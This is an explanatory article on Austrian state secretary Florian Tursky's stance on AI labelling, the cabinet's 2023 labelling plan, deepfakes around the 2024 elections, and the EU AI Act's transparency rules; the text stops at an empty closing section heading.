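# Florian Tursky on deepfakes, ChatGPT and the labelling of AI-generated content

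## Florian Tursky's office and the kinds of AI label

Florian Tursky is an Austrian politician of the People's Party (ÖVP), the conservative party that led the federal government during his time in national politics. From May 2022 to March 2024 he was state secretary in the Ministry of Finance, responsible for digitalisation and telecommunications. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of everyday politics. His office had to deal with a question raised by generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video, which was whether people have a right to know when a machine has answered them or made what they are looking at.

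Austria and the European Union both favoured labelling, and in September 2023 the Austrian cabinet announced that it would seek a national labelling requirement before the EU's own rules took effect. "Labelling AI" can mean putting a notice on a chat window, a caption under a picture or an invisible signal in a file, and a government can require any one of these without the others.

### From Tyrol to the finance ministry and back

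Tursky studied press relations in Krems, started out in the ÖVP's youth organisation in Tyrol and held management jobs at a marketing firm and at the company 3D-Elements, according to his 4GAMECHANGERS speaker profile, *Florian Tursky*. He then worked for Tyrol's governor, Günther Platter. CES, the Las Vegas technology fair, has a similar profile, also titled *Florian Tursky*, which dates his time as press officer to 2017–2018 and as the governor's head of office to 2018–2022.

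Tursky took office as state secretary on 11 May 2022, when digital affairs still belonged to a different ministry. In his first speech to the National Council, the lower house of parliament, on 18 May, he thanked two former ministers for departments that he was "soon" to take over. The government dissolved the ministry responsible for digital affairs on 18 July and gave digital policy and e-government to the finance ministry, according to the Austrian Federal Chancellery's *Ministers and State Secretaries*.

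Tursky resigned as state secretary on 13 March 2024, while running for mayor of Innsbruck, the Tyrolean capital. Earlier that year, Peter Nindler had reported in the *Tiroler Tageszeitung* that Tursky would stay in office during the campaign and step down after the vote. In the election on 14 April, his list, a merger of the ÖVP with two allied groups, won 10.3% of the ballots cast at polling stations. That was 21.1 percentage points less than the three groups had won together in 2018, according to the City of Innsbruck's *Gemeinderats- und Bürgermeisterwahl* (2024). Johannes Anzengruber, a former ÖVP deputy mayor running on his own list, won the run-off.

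Tursky's successor was Claudia Plakolm, also of the ÖVP, who had been a state secretary in the Federal Chancellery since December 2021. The Industriellenvereinigung, the federation of Austrian industry, named her as the next holder of the digital portfolio on the day he announced his resignation, but she did not legally receive it until 1 May 2024. In April 2024 Karl-Arthur Arlamovsky, a member of the Federal Council, the upper house, for the liberal party NEOS, complained that she had been acting since mid-March as if the portfolio were already hers. A speaker in the Austrian Parliament noted that broadband and the federal computing centre stayed with the finance ministry. For the history of AI labelling, the practical cut-off is 13 March, after which Tursky no longer spoke for the government on the subject.

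### What a state secretary can decide

An Austrian state secretary ranks below a minister. Under Article 78 of the constitution, reproduced in the legal database JUSLINE as *Art. 78 B-VG*, a state secretary helps a minister run the ministry and represents the minister in parliament. The minister may also delegate particular tasks if the state secretary agrees, but the state secretary must still follow the minister's instructions. Tursky's superior was Magnus Brunner, the finance minister.

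According to the Austrian Parliament's *The Government*, state secretaries are not members of the government. They may attend the Council of Ministers, the cabinet's meeting, but cannot vote there, as Arlamovsky pointed out in October 2022. Their authority inside the ministry depends on what the minister delegates to them. Wolfgang Gerstl, the ÖVP's spokesman on the constitution, told the National Council in April 2024 that some state secretaries do whatever the minister asks, while others have a defined field. Only those with a defined field can give orders to the ministry's staff. When Gerstl spoke, Parliament was about to require ministers to publish the scope of each delegation in the official gazette. Ministers had no such duty while Tursky was in office, so the limits of his authority are harder to establish than those of later state secretaries.

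Article 73 of the constitution, in JUSLINE's *Art. 73 B-VG*, allows a minister to send a state secretary to the Council of the European Union, where the member states' ministers negotiate and adopt EU laws. The state secretary can then negotiate on a given measure and cast Austria's vote. Tursky could therefore vote for Austria on a European AI law in Brussels, although he could not vote on an Austrian AI plan in the cabinet in Vienna.

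Tursky could not make rules alone in any area. In Austria, parliament passes the laws, although most bills come from the government. A general duty on companies or private persons to label AI therefore needed either a majority in the National Council or a European law. When Tursky announced that something would have to carry a label, he was stating a political aim, which created no obligation for anyone.

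### Opportunities first, with some uses off limits

Tursky's initial programme did not include AI. In his speech to the Federal Council on 2 June 2022, he described his job as coordinating between ministries, provinces and municipalities, and named digital administration, broadband and digital skills as his priorities. He did not mention AI in his budget speech of 15 November 2022 either, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. He argued in that speech that digitalisation would produce winners and losers, as globalisation had, and that Austria should aim to be among the winners. He said large firms from the United States and China had to accept a common set of rules, and he wanted those rules to be European, not Austrian. He cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as proof that this could work. Ten months later the cabinet was planning to act on labelling before Europe did, which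 was a little at odds with his preference for European rules.

By the following summer, Tursky was discussing AI as a topic in its own right. In a speech to the Federal Council on 13 July 2023, the day Google's chatbot Bard became available in Austria, he said he expected "enormous" progress and opportunities from AI. He disagreed with a Social Democratic member who feared that it would directly eliminate jobs, replying that industry was turning to digital tools because it could not find enough workers. He granted that the technology frightened people, and compared it to genetic engineering, where society had also had to permit some things and forbid others. As an example of something to forbid, he gave social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour.

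Tursky set out his position most fully in his speech to the National Council of 31 January 2024, near the end of his term. He recalled that the planned AI law had been a small item on the agenda at his first EU meeting, in June 2022, and that journalists had not cared when he talked to them about it. After ChatGPT arrived, he heard complaints both that Europe was regulating again while others innovated and that AI was here and Europe had still not regulated it. His answer drew on "digital humanism", the idea that people stand at the centre of digitalisation, which he used to justify limits on certain uses of AI. He said he had fought, "not to everyone's delight", against the unrestricted use of AI in insurance. But much of the speech concerned legal certainty for small and medium-sized companies, which cannot afford the legal departments of the large American providers, and it ended with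 Austria's opportunities.

The law he was defending there is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties applying in stages after that. As a regulation, it binds companies and authorities in every member state without needing a national law, though each state has to set up bodies to supervise it. Tursky's whole term fell between the proposal and the entry into force, when the Act was still under negotiation and nobody in Austria had to obey it yet.

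He liked the AI Act because it sorts uses of AI by risk, which he pictured as a pyramid, rather than regulating AI as such. Digital Austria, the government's digitalisation platform, summarised the levels in its report on 2023. At the top are uses with an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by the state. High-risk uses come next, such as software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Below them are uses that require transparency for users, and at the bottom is everything else, which is largely unregulated. Labels belong to the transparency group. They suit a politician with Tursky's outlook because a label responds to the public's unease while letting a product stay on the market. The summary gives "chatbots or AI-generated content" as examples for that group without distinguishing between them, although the difference matters a lot for labelling.

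How much this outlook led to work on AI was disputed. Gerhard Deimek, of the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ), told the National Council in April 2024 that Tursky had done nothing for AI research or for attracting companies. Deimek was a political opponent, and he left out the advisory office for AI that the government had been preparing. But Tursky's supporters did not emphasise AI either. In his farewell thanks, Gerstl mentioned digital identity documents and broadband, and the industry federation praised broadband and e-government.

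### Three things called a label

The term "AI label" can refer to labels that have little in common. Suppose a small town puts a chatbot on its website to answer residents' questions, and also has it write an article about a new parking scheme for the municipal newsletter. Meanwhile, somebody uses a video generator to make a fake clip of the mayor announcing that the tap water is unsafe, and the clip circulates. The chatbot, the article and the clip could each carry an AI label.

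| Kind of label | What it looks like in the town | Who applies it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction notice | A line in the chat window: "You are talking to an AI system" | The company that built the chatbot, or the town hall that runs it | The resident who is typing |
| Content label | A line under the newsletter article, or a caption on the video | Whoever publishes the article or the video | Readers and viewers |
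| Machine-readable mark | A hidden signal in the text, or in the video file | The company whose system generated the text or video | Software, for instance at a video platform or in a newsroom |

An interaction notice tells the resident that she is talking to a chatbot and not a clerk, and it has served its purpose once she knows. It applies only to that conversation. If she copies the chatbot's answer into an email to her neighbour, the neighbour sees ordinary text. The newsletter's readers also see ordinary text, because they never opened the chat window. An interaction notice makes no sense for the video, since people who watch a clip are not conversing with anything.

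A content label is a visible or audible notice attached to the content itself, such as a printed line, a caption or a spoken announcement at the start of a recording. Unlike the notice in the chat window, it reaches people who had no contact with the AI system. Its weakness is that it relies on the publisher to add it. The town hall has no reason to hide how it wrote an article about parking, but the person who invented the mayor's warning does, and will leave the label off.

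Machine-readable marks are an attempt to avoid relying on that person. The company behind the video generator builds the mark into its product, so every clip carries it whether or not the user wants it. The mark can be a note in the data attached to the file, recording which system made the file, or a watermark embedded in the content itself. Some watermarks are visible, like a logo in the corner of the picture, and these work as content labels. Hidden ones are tiny changes to the image or sound that only a detection program notices. Text is harder to mark. A system can favour certain words in a pattern that software later recognises, but a two-line answer has too few words for a reliable pattern.

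A hidden mark helps viewers only if a program detects it and shows them the result, so it does not help users of a video platform that never checks for it. A screenshot or a new upload can also strip the attached data from a file. Hidden watermarks survive more handling, but a determined user can damage them too.

The video of the mayor is a deepfake, which the AI Act defines as an image, sound or video recording that is generated or altered with AI, resembles real people, objects, places or events, and would falsely appear authentic. The definition excludes text, so the newsletter article cannot be a deepfake, even if it is misleading. It also excludes an obvious cartoon of the mayor, because nobody would take it for a recording. It does not require bad intent. If the mayor agreed to a realistic AI video in which she greets visitors in fluent Japanese, a language she does not speak, that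 would also be a deepfake.

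## From ChatGPT to the Austrian cabinet's labelling plan

Tursky dated the start of the Austrian debate on AI to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then, he told the National Council on 31 January 2024, many people had perhaps associated AI with the Terminator or with *Knight Rider*, the television series about a talking car. Now everyone could try it on a phone. He said Austrian industry had worked with AI for decades, but politicians had failed to make the public understand the subject, and he regretted that it had taken a large American company to do so.

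On 15 February 2024 Tursky gave the Federal Council much the same history. He said that eighteen months earlier he could not have interested anyone in the Austrian media or public in the AI Act. He welcomed the new interest as an awakening, because people could suddenly picture what AI might mean for their own jobs. Tursky was describing his own record and had an incentive to present himself as early to the subject. His account of the general lack of interest is still credible, because his own speeches of June and November 2022 did not mention AI.

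ChatGPT, the product that changed the debate, answered members of the public in fluent sentences. Factory software and insurers' risk models had been in use for years, but people could not converse with them. A rule that people must know when they are talking to a machine is a natural response to a product like ChatGPT, which may help explain why the Austrian cabinet later chose that rule over a label on texts or pictures.

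### Blocks and bans in the spring of 2023

On 30 March 2023 Austria's National Council (Nationalrat) debated the effects of chatbots on consumers. One speaker described the day's business as a first step: finding out how chatbots such as ChatGPT affect consumer behaviour and how people of different ages use them. The speaker also worried that autocrats and demagogues would use the technology to manipulate people.

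Italy went much further on the same day. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily limit the processing of personal data for ChatGPT in the country (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy until the end of April. A paper of the German parliament (Bundestag, 2023) traced the order to a data leak on 20 March that had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details.

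The Italian authority asked for a different kind of transparency from an AI label. It wanted OpenAI to tell users how it processed their data and to get their permission before using the data to develop the software further. The German broadcaster DW, in *EU: ChatGPT spurs debate about AI regulation* (2023), judged that the authority was less concerned about AI itself than about breaches of data protection law. A notice telling users that they were interacting with an AI would not have addressed these concerns, since people who open ChatGPT already know that.

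That April, Tursky also spoke of keeping products off the market for a different reason. The Chinese government had announced plans to prescribe an ideological orientation for AI systems. On 13 April, Tursky said the EU would have to shut Chinese-made AI systems out of its market if China carried out these plans, according to *Austria calls for ban on AI systems from China* (2023) by the German news service Table.Media. He was concerned about what such systems would tell people, and a label identifying an answer as AI-generated does not reveal whose political line the system follows. Austria could not impose such a ban alone, because it concerned access to the whole European market.

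On 5 June 2023, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, called on online platforms to label AI-generated content as part of the EU's voluntary code of practice against disinformation. She addressed the platforms that distribute such content rather than the people who make it. A platform can label a fake video even if its maker will not, provided that it can recognise the video as AI-generated. Her call was a political request that the companies had no legal duty to follow.

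### "Any form of artificial intelligence"

The Austrian government had included AI in the Digital Austria Act, a wider programme of 117 measures that was not a law despite its name. The cabinet paper of 1 June 2023, published by the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt, 2023), put Tursky in charge of coordinating the programme and left priorities and funding to the budget negotiations. Tursky accepted the description of the programme as a statement of intentions.

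On 13 July 2023, the Federal Council (Bundesrat) debated the opportunities of digitalisation for the federal government and the provinces. The agenda listed Tursky as the finance minister's stand-in (Bundesrat, 2023). He spoke twice. His first speech, which included a comparison to genetic engineering, did not mention labels. An FPÖ speaker then complained of surveillance and vanishing privacy, and warned against Tursky's plans for AI.

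When Tursky spoke again, about half an hour after his first speech, he said he had no intention of banning AI in Austria. Schools needed it too, he said, provided they used it wisely. But he said AI had to be labelled, and he had therefore started an initiative to make this compulsory in future for "any form of artificial intelligence", not only AI provided by the state. Members of the two governing parties, the ÖVP and the Greens, applauded, as did the Social Democrat Stefan Schennach, who called out that this was necessary.

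This demand was much broader than the plan the cabinet adopted two months later. It covered private companies as well as public offices and had no exceptions. Taken literally, it would require labels on spam filters and satellite navigation, which Tursky almost certainly did not intend. He did not say who would have to apply the label, what it should look like or whether it would require an Austrian law. He also did not mention watermarks in either speech.

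It is also unclear whether he wanted labels on AI systems or on what they produce. He spoke of AI itself, which suggests a notice on a chatbot. But he had just been talking about schools, where teachers also worry about homework written by chatbots, and a notice in the chat window does not help a teacher who sees only the finished essay. Still, he did not mention labels on essays, images or videos, though this was an obvious place to do so if he wanted them.

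Replying to a member named Pröller, Tursky then agreed that certain highly critical AI systems should need approval, and said that the AI Act provided for this. He did not want companies to use AI without restriction when selecting job applicants or handling insurance. The final Act is less strict than the word "approval" suggests. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), by the Austrian Court of Audit (Rechnungshof), outside bodies check compliance only in limited cases involving high-risk biometric systems. In the speech, Tursky treated labels as a condition for allowing AI in general, with restrictions or bans for particular dangers.

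### The plan of 20 September 2023

The cabinet adopted its package of AI measures, the *KI-Maßnahmenpaket* (Bundeskanzleramt, 2023), on 20 September 2023. The minutes published by the Bundeskanzleramt (2023) list it as a joint report by the finance minister and the climate minister. The four-page text has five parts: preparations for an AI authority, including an advisory office; the labelling duty; a revision of the 2021 national AI strategy; AI courses for the public; and a regular survey of how people and companies use AI, the KI-Monitor.

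The ministers wrote that Austria could not wait until early 2025 for European rules, because by then AI would be many times more powerful and countless algorithms would be on the market without anyone knowing their "content and orientation". That worry resembles Tursky's objection to Chinese systems in April. A labelling duty does little to address it, because people learn only that they are dealing with AI, not how its makers have shaped its answers.

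The part on labels, headed "Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-Systeme" (labelling duty for AI systems), is three sentences long. In the first, the ministers noted that the planned AI Act would impose extensive transparency duties on high-risk and low-risk systems. The second described one of these duties. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name, would have to design systems meant for interaction with people so that people learn they are interacting with AI, with an exception for law enforcement. In the third, the ministers committed Austria to developing "such" a labelling duty for AI applications, "insbesondere in der Verwaltung" (above all in public administration), before the AI Act entered into force.

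The word "such" refers back to the second sentence, so the Austrian plan would have required an interaction notice. The European Commission's 2021 draft also contained a duty to disclose deepfakes, which the ministers could have brought forward as well, but they left out that duty and every other kind of content label. In the example of the small town, the plan would have covered only the chatbot, not the newsletter article or the fake video of the mayor.

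The phrase "above all in public administration" is looser. It did not exclude private companies, so it was compatible with Tursky's demand in July, but it emphasised the state's own systems, whereas he had wanted labelling to go beyond them. Starting with the state was practical because ministers could tell their own offices to put a notice on a chatbot without passing a law. A duty on companies would have required a majority in parliament, for rules that a European regulation was about to replace.

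The commitment was weak. The ministers undertook to "develop" a labelling duty, which is less than introducing one, and they did not say who would have to comply. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for building in the notice, but a ministry that buys a chatbot from a software company is usually a deployer, the party that uses the system. A duty "in public administration" would therefore have needed its own rule on whether the supplier or the office adds the notice. There was also no penalty for leaving it out. The cabinet merely took note of the package with approval and invited the ministers responsible to act within their existing budgets.

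Two ministers signed the plan: Magnus Brunner, Tursky's superior at the finance ministry, and Leonore Gewessler of the Greens, whose climate ministry was also responsible for innovation and technology. Tursky did not sign it, but that is weak evidence about his influence because a state secretary is not a member of the cabinet. Ministers had also signed the paper on the Digital Austria Act, although he was to coordinate it. It is reasonable to connect him with the labelling plan, since the finance ministry was responsible for digital policy and he had already claimed the labelling initiative as his own in July. But the only task the plan assigned to the state secretary by title was to draw up a concept for the KI-Monitor. When Tursky described the government's AI measures to the National Council in January 2024, he mentioned the advisory office, the revised strategy and the courses, but not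 the label. He returned to transparency two weeks later in the Federal Council.

### From a duty to a voluntary code

In preparation for the label, the government had surveyed its ministries by early 2024 about which AI applications they used, according to Rozgonyi (2024) in *New service centre for artificial intelligence at the RTR-GmbH*, an article for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Rozgonyi still expected Austria to introduce a labelling requirement before the AI Act came into force.

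In June 2024, shortly before the Act entered into force, the Rechnungshof was finishing its audit and the labelling duty was still "in planning". So was the KI-Monitor, the one task assigned to Tursky, who had resigned three months earlier. The revised strategy was also late. The cabinet had wanted it in the first half of 2024, but *Umsetzungsplan 2024* (2024), the climate ministry (BMK) implementation plan that updated the strategy, appeared only in November.

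In May 2024, responsibility for the label moved with the department for digital affairs from the finance ministry to the Federal Chancellery. The Rechnungshof recommended adding projects that concerned several ministries, including the label, to the implementation plan so that the government could monitor them together. The Chancellery and the climate ministry replied that the label was already in the plan. But the auditors found no timetables, costs or measurable targets in the published version.

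The auditors also described the label slightly differently from the cabinet. In their list of projects, its purpose was to inform citizens about the use of AI in administrative procedures. That could include software that sorts applications in the background. Such software affects applicants, but an interaction notice does not cover it because they never talk to it. The four ministries that the Rechnungshof examined had 35 AI applications and projects in June 2024, and none had binding internal rules on using or developing AI.

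By July 2025 the government had settled on the narrower version. On 9 July, Austria's contact point added an entry on the label to the OECD's database of national AI policies. The entry, *AI Labeling* (2025), describes the label as a voluntary code of conduct for the federal administration, modelled on the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act. The label was to cover only AI systems that interact with citizens, and the entry expressly excludes AI-generated content. Almost two years after the cabinet's decision, the project was still "proposed or under development".

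The plan no longer covered private companies or most of the public sector. The code would not cover the small town's chatbot, because a town hall is not a federal office. A federal ministry could publish an AI-written press release without a label, and even its chatbot would carry the notice only if the ministry chose to take part. The difficulty of passing a law may explain why the government left the regulation of companies to the EU, but not why the code was voluntary for federal offices, since ministers can give binding instructions to their own staff.

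The project had become more ambitious in one respect, as the label would also show a category based on how independently an AI system works and how much effect it has. The Chancellery was developing the rating method. A chatbot that gives opening hours could then be in a different category from a system that helps decide on a grant, so citizens would learn more from the label than just that they are dealing with AI.

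The rating method also gave officials more to work out before they could introduce even a simple notice. On 5 November 2025, the Federal Chancellery presentation *Künstliche Intelligenz in der österreichischen Verwaltung* (Denner, 2025) still listed the label, along with the KI-Monitor, among the government's digital projects. The EU's transparency duties were due to apply nine months later.

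## Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Austria held two nationwide elections in 2024, for the European Parliament in June and for the National Council in September. Early that year parliament was setting up the AI Service Desk (KI-Servicestelle), an office that advises companies and citizens on AI. It belongs to RTR, the operating company of the media and telecoms regulator KommAustria, and its planned budget was €700,000 a year, according to Rozgonyi. Tursky expected it to become the authority that would enforce the AI Act. The National Council debated the office on 31 January and the Federal Council on 15 February, and deepfakes came up in both debates.

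### An appeal to the parties

On 31 January, Süleyman Zorba of the Greens, the coalition partner of Tursky's ÖVP, warned about deepfakes. Zorba (2024) recalled that fake nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift had appeared on social media the week before, and that it had become harder to search for her name on X. He said a famous singer could defend herself, but anyone could now make such pictures of anyone, as had happened to girls at a school in Spain. He also cited a recent defence ministry warning about disinformation campaigns, which deepfakes would make more dangerous for democracy.

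Zorba ended with an appeal to parliament. He suspected that the temptation to use AI for campaigning or disinformation would be great in a "super election year", and he asked the parties not to use these tools "stark" (heavily). He didn't ask them to avoid AI entirely or to label what they made with it, so a party could have honoured the request while posting a few unlabelled AI images. Nobody would have checked whether the parties complied, but Zorba was at least addressing the people who were about to produce the campaign material.

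Tursky, who was running for mayor of Innsbruck that spring, spoke directly after him and did not respond to the appeal or mention deepfakes or elections. He announced 4,500 workshops on digital skills for that year, with AI as a main subject.

Two weeks later, in the Federal Council, Tursky did mention deepfakes, listing them with fake news and cybercrime as areas where offline rules must not get lost. He said the EU had been working on these issues since before the AI Act, and pointed to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which was about to become fully applicable. He called it probably the most important European digital law because it gave citizens rights against the large platforms. KommAustria would help people in Austria claim those rights.

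He then turned to the transparency duty in the AI Act. Agreeing with an FPÖ speaker, he said the most important thing would be to tell citizens at all times: "Jetzt sind Sie mit einer künstlichen Intelligenz konfrontiert" (you are now facing an artificial intelligence). This reads most naturally as a demand to notify people when they are interacting with an AI, which does not help a voter who sees a forged speech on her phone. His wording could also cover such a video, but Tursky did not apply it that way, and he had just treated deepfakes as a matter for platform law. The measure he considered most important therefore did little about the election risk Zorba had described.

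### Preparations without the digital ministry

Part of the explanation may be that another ministry was responsible for deepfakes. In October 2020 the National Council had unanimously asked the government for a strategy against them, which led to the Bundesministerium für Inneres' *Aktionsplan Deepfake* (2022). The interior ministry wrote it with the Chancellery and the foreign, justice and defence ministries. The finance ministry, where Tursky worked, was not among them.

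The plan consists largely of scenarios, each with a list of responses. In one, a forged video of a head of state or a member of the government sets off mass demonstrations and a political crisis. Another concerns a deepfake published to influence an election or a referendum. Here the ministries pointed to two existing criminal offences, deceiving voters and spreading false news during an election (sections 263 and 264 of the criminal code), and saw no need for new ones. But they doubted how much the law could achieve, since people spread deepfakes anonymously, in large numbers and without disclosing that they are fake.

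In most of the scenarios, the response is detection software, which the state was to develop or buy. Labels are mentioned only once, briefly, in a passage on satire, with the condition that they leave artistic freedom intact. The planned measures include media education, research and more duties for online platforms, but no labelling duty.

In April 2024 the Social Democrat Katharina Kucharowits asked what had become of the plan. The interior minister, Gerhard Karner (2024), replied on 11 June, two days after the European election. His ministry had taken part in a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imagined disinformation campaign and practise their response. It had held a public event on disinformation on 24 May, and all its staff had to complete an online course on deepfakes. The police had been recording deepfakes systematically since 1 January. Karner declined to give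 a full list of measures, citing official secrecy.

Karner did not say whether his ministry had obtained the detection software, on which the plan relied most, only that it was in constant contact with scientific institutions to identify solutions. The defence ministry had already said that it had not obtained any. In August, the month before the national election, Chancellor Karl Nehammer (2024) wrote that the Chancellery had not commissioned any such software either.

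Nehammer described a more practical arrangement, a "core group" on disinformation in which heads of department from several ministries met the intelligence services. The group had met eight times. It monitored threats, built contacts with KommAustria and the social media platforms so that officials could act quickly, and worked on a standard procedure for handling campaigns aimed at Austria. The finance ministry was missing from this group too. Before the national election, RTR published a brochure advising voters on how to protect themselves from manipulation. In it, RTR reminded them that anyone who passes on unchecked information can unwittingly aid such manipulation.

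### What platforms had to do

The DSA, which Tursky had pointed to, provides for content labels. Article 35 applies to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and take suitable measures against them. *Kommerzielle Verwendung bearbeiteter oder künstlich generierter Fotografien* (2025), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, quotes the relevant measure in full. It is a prominent label on generated or manipulated images, sound and video, which are described in nearly the same terms as deepfakes in the AI Act. Platforms are also to give users an easy way to indicate such content.

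Article 35 covers the fake video of the small town's mayor if the video circulates on a large platform and the platform recognises it. But each platform's measures have to fit the risks found in its own assessment, so platforms have more discretion than they would under an order to label every deepfake. Article 35 does not cover smaller services or text. The research service noted in January 2025 that no general labelling duty existed for print media or posters, which still matter in German and Austrian campaigns.

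### Few known deepfakes, many unlabelled images

There is little public information about deepfakes in Austria's 2024 elections. After the European election, Nehammer confirmed that foreign manipulation of information had increased across the EU, as officials had expected, but said they had found no large-scale disinformation campaign against Austria in connection with the vote. This does not rule out individual deepfakes. Kucharowits asked about those directly, but on 12 August Karner refused to answer, citing public order and security. Both replies predate the national election.

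Nentwich, Bettin and colleagues (2025) could look back on the whole year in *Generative KI und Demokratie*, a study by the Austrian Academy of Sciences for parliament. They collected international examples of political deepfakes, but concluded that such tools were not yet used on a large scale in Europe or Austria and were not yet a massive problem there.

The question was still in dispute on 10 June 2026, when the Nationalrat (2026) debated a motion on deepfakes. Dagmar Belakowitsch of the FPÖ pointed out that the word appeared once in the government's 2024 report on cybersecurity, the latest available, and never in the 2025 crime report. Since the police had been recording deepfakes for more than two years by then, the omission suggests that they were not a leading category of crime. It is weaker evidence about elections, because a misleading campaign clip may break no law and few people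 who see one will report it to the police.

Findings from other countries were similar. The German parliament's technology assessment office, TAB (2024), summarised a joint report by its European counterparts and recorded no lasting effects of AI on the 2024 elections up to that point. Individual cases are harder to judge. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake audio recording circulated that targeted the liberal candidate Michal Šimečka, who narrowly lost. According to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, the recording's late release made it hard to correct, and it is hardly possible to determine whether it contributed to his defeat.

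The best figures come from the German campaign of early 2025. Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025), in *A new face of political advertising?*, examined the official Instagram accounts of the main German parties and their youth organisations from 12 January to election day on 23 February. They collected 1,553 images from the parties and 315 from the youth organisations, and classified 68 of the total, about 3.6%, as entirely AI-generated. None of the 68 had a label.

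More than half of the images (39) came from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), and AI-generated pictures made up around 50% of what the party posted. The youth organisation of the Social Democrats posted 13, and the CSU, the Bavarian conservative party, posted eight. About three quarters of the images looked like photographs. The largest group was symbolic pictures, with 32 images. Another 26 showed invented "ordinary citizens", alone or in groups, who appeared to stand for the party's message. Only four were portraits of politicians.

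The true number could be higher. The researchers identified the images by eye, from clues such as strange textures, distorted faces and objects that did not fit together, so they would have missed any without visible flaws. They also left out real photographs altered with AI, and did not cover TikTok or the accounts of private supporters. Still, the study shows that the parties' own accounts used AI images for purposes other than faking speeches by their opponents.

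### The case for labels

The argument for a content label is strong in the case of the invented citizens. A testimonial persuades because a real person seems willing to publicly support a party, and a "made with AI" label would remove that impression. A duty to add one would also be easy to enforce, because the party's name is on the account. None of the German parties labelled these images voluntarily, which suggests that an appeal like Zorba's would have had little effect without a rule requiring labels.

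However, a rule written only for deepfakes might miss these images. An image of an invented woman at an invented bus stop resembles no existing person or place, so it is doubtful whether the DSA's wording covers it. Politicians in 2024 talked most about the danger of forged recordings of real people, but most of what Geise and colleagues could count was not of that kind.

Forged recordings are a harder case because forgers will leave the label off, and even people whose identity is known may do so. In November 2023, German activists released a video in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz appeared to call for a ban on the AfD. TAB noted that the video had no label, although the group was known for working on the border between satire and politics. The federal government obtained an injunction from a court in Berlin. It could do so because it knew whom to sue, which is seldom the case when a video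 comes from an anonymous account.

Förster, Deck and colleagues (2025) accepted this objection in *A Multi-Level Strategy for Deepfake Content Moderation under EU Regulation*. They argued that users outside the EU can use generators to which EU rules do not apply, and that even users inside the EU may not comply. They therefore proposed that platforms check content in two steps. The platform first looks for technical marks. A positive mark identifies AI-generated material, which the platform can label at once, and a negative mark certifies that a recording is unaltered. Content without a mark goes to the second step, which combines detection software with the judgement of professional fact-checkers or larger groups of users.

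The advantage of this design is that honest users reduce the platform's work. If most AI content arrives with a mark, the platform can reserve its more intensive checks for the rest. The second step is much less dependable. Förster and colleagues, who based their proposal on a review of 54 publications, found that detection software loses accuracy when new generators appear, that there are too few independent experts for the volume of content, and that outsiders can manipulate a crowd's verdict. Nentwich and colleagues were even more pessimistic, expecting that, even in the long term, it would remain hardly possible to identify AI-generated content unambiguously by technical means.

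Partial labelling could also mislead voters. Once they are used to seeing labels on AI images, they may take an unlabelled picture for a genuine photograph. The more reliably honest users label their images, the more convincing a forger's unlabelled fake would become. A label also doesn't show whether a message is true. A party would have to label a synthetic photograph illustrating an accurate claim about energy prices, but not a real photograph with a false caption. Voters would have to learn that a label only describes how a picture was made, and that its absence proves very little.

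Labels can establish a norm for people who have a reputation to lose. If parties, broadcasters and companies routinely label AI-generated content, a campaign caught hiding its use of an AI image has broken a rule, and its opponents can point this out. In the National Council's debate of June 2026, a speaker said funny videos should remain legal if they were labelled, but called for legal action against deepfakes made to manipulate elections. Nentwich and colleagues likewise recommended comprehensive labelling and a ban on political deepfakes intended to cause harm. They also proposed a code of conduct for AI in politics, which would have let parties sign up to what Zorba had appealed for.

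The Austrian Institute for Applied Telecommunications (ÖIAT) wanted platforms to take more of the responsibility. Its policy paper *Deepfakes* (2026) notes that platforms do not have to remove a deepfake merely because it lacks a label. The institute called for visible labels on social media that do not depend on what the uploader declares. It also wanted an emergency procedure for election periods. When there are plausible signs of deception, authorities would first examine the material, then ask platforms through a fixed channel to limit its reach, and issue a public correction. The procedure is aimed at the problem Slovakia had in 2023, when the recording appeared so close to the vote that there was little time to expose it.

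## What the EU AI Act requires, compared with Tursky's position

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply throughout the EU on 2 August 2026. They cover interaction notices, machine-readable marks and content labels. Tursky and the cabinet had clearly asked only for interaction notices, which are among the oldest parts of the article.

### Which duties came before ChatGPT

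Article 52 of the European Commission's April 2021 draft set out the transparency duties. Companies that developed AI systems for talking to people had to make sure those people knew they were dealing with AI. Anyone using emotion recognition, or software that sorts people by biometric features, had to tell the people exposed to it. Anyone using AI to make a deepfake had to disclose that the content was artificial. The draft came out a year and a half before ChatGPT. The member states' governments kept the same basic duties in their joint position, which they agreed on in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release.

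The European Parliament responded to ChatGPT in its own version of the AI Act in the spring of 2023. That May, the law professor Philipp Hacker described the new "ChatGPT rule" to a committee of the German parliament. According to his *Stellungnahme* (Hacker, 2023), developers of generative AI would have to meet the transparency duty in Article 52, prevent their systems from breaking EU law and disclose copyrighted training material. He considered the transparency part a step in the right direction, but it covered only developers' duties to their users. He argued that users should, in some cases, also have duties to the people who receive the content, to combat fake news.

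The article became Article 50 in the final Act, which added two duties that were not in the 2021 draft. Providers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks on what their systems produce, and deployers must label certain AI-written texts. The text label partly does what Hacker wanted, because it informs readers who never used the chatbot.

The cabinet plan of September 2023 therefore picked out a duty that had been in the draft Act for more than two years. When Tursky told the Federal Council in February 2024 that people must always know when they face an AI, the EU's negotiators had already agreed on the final Act, but he still described only the older duty. He could vote for Austria in the Council of the EU, but the fight he recalled in his January 2024 speech was about insurance, so it gives no basis for crediting him with any part of Article 50.

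### The notice on a chatbot

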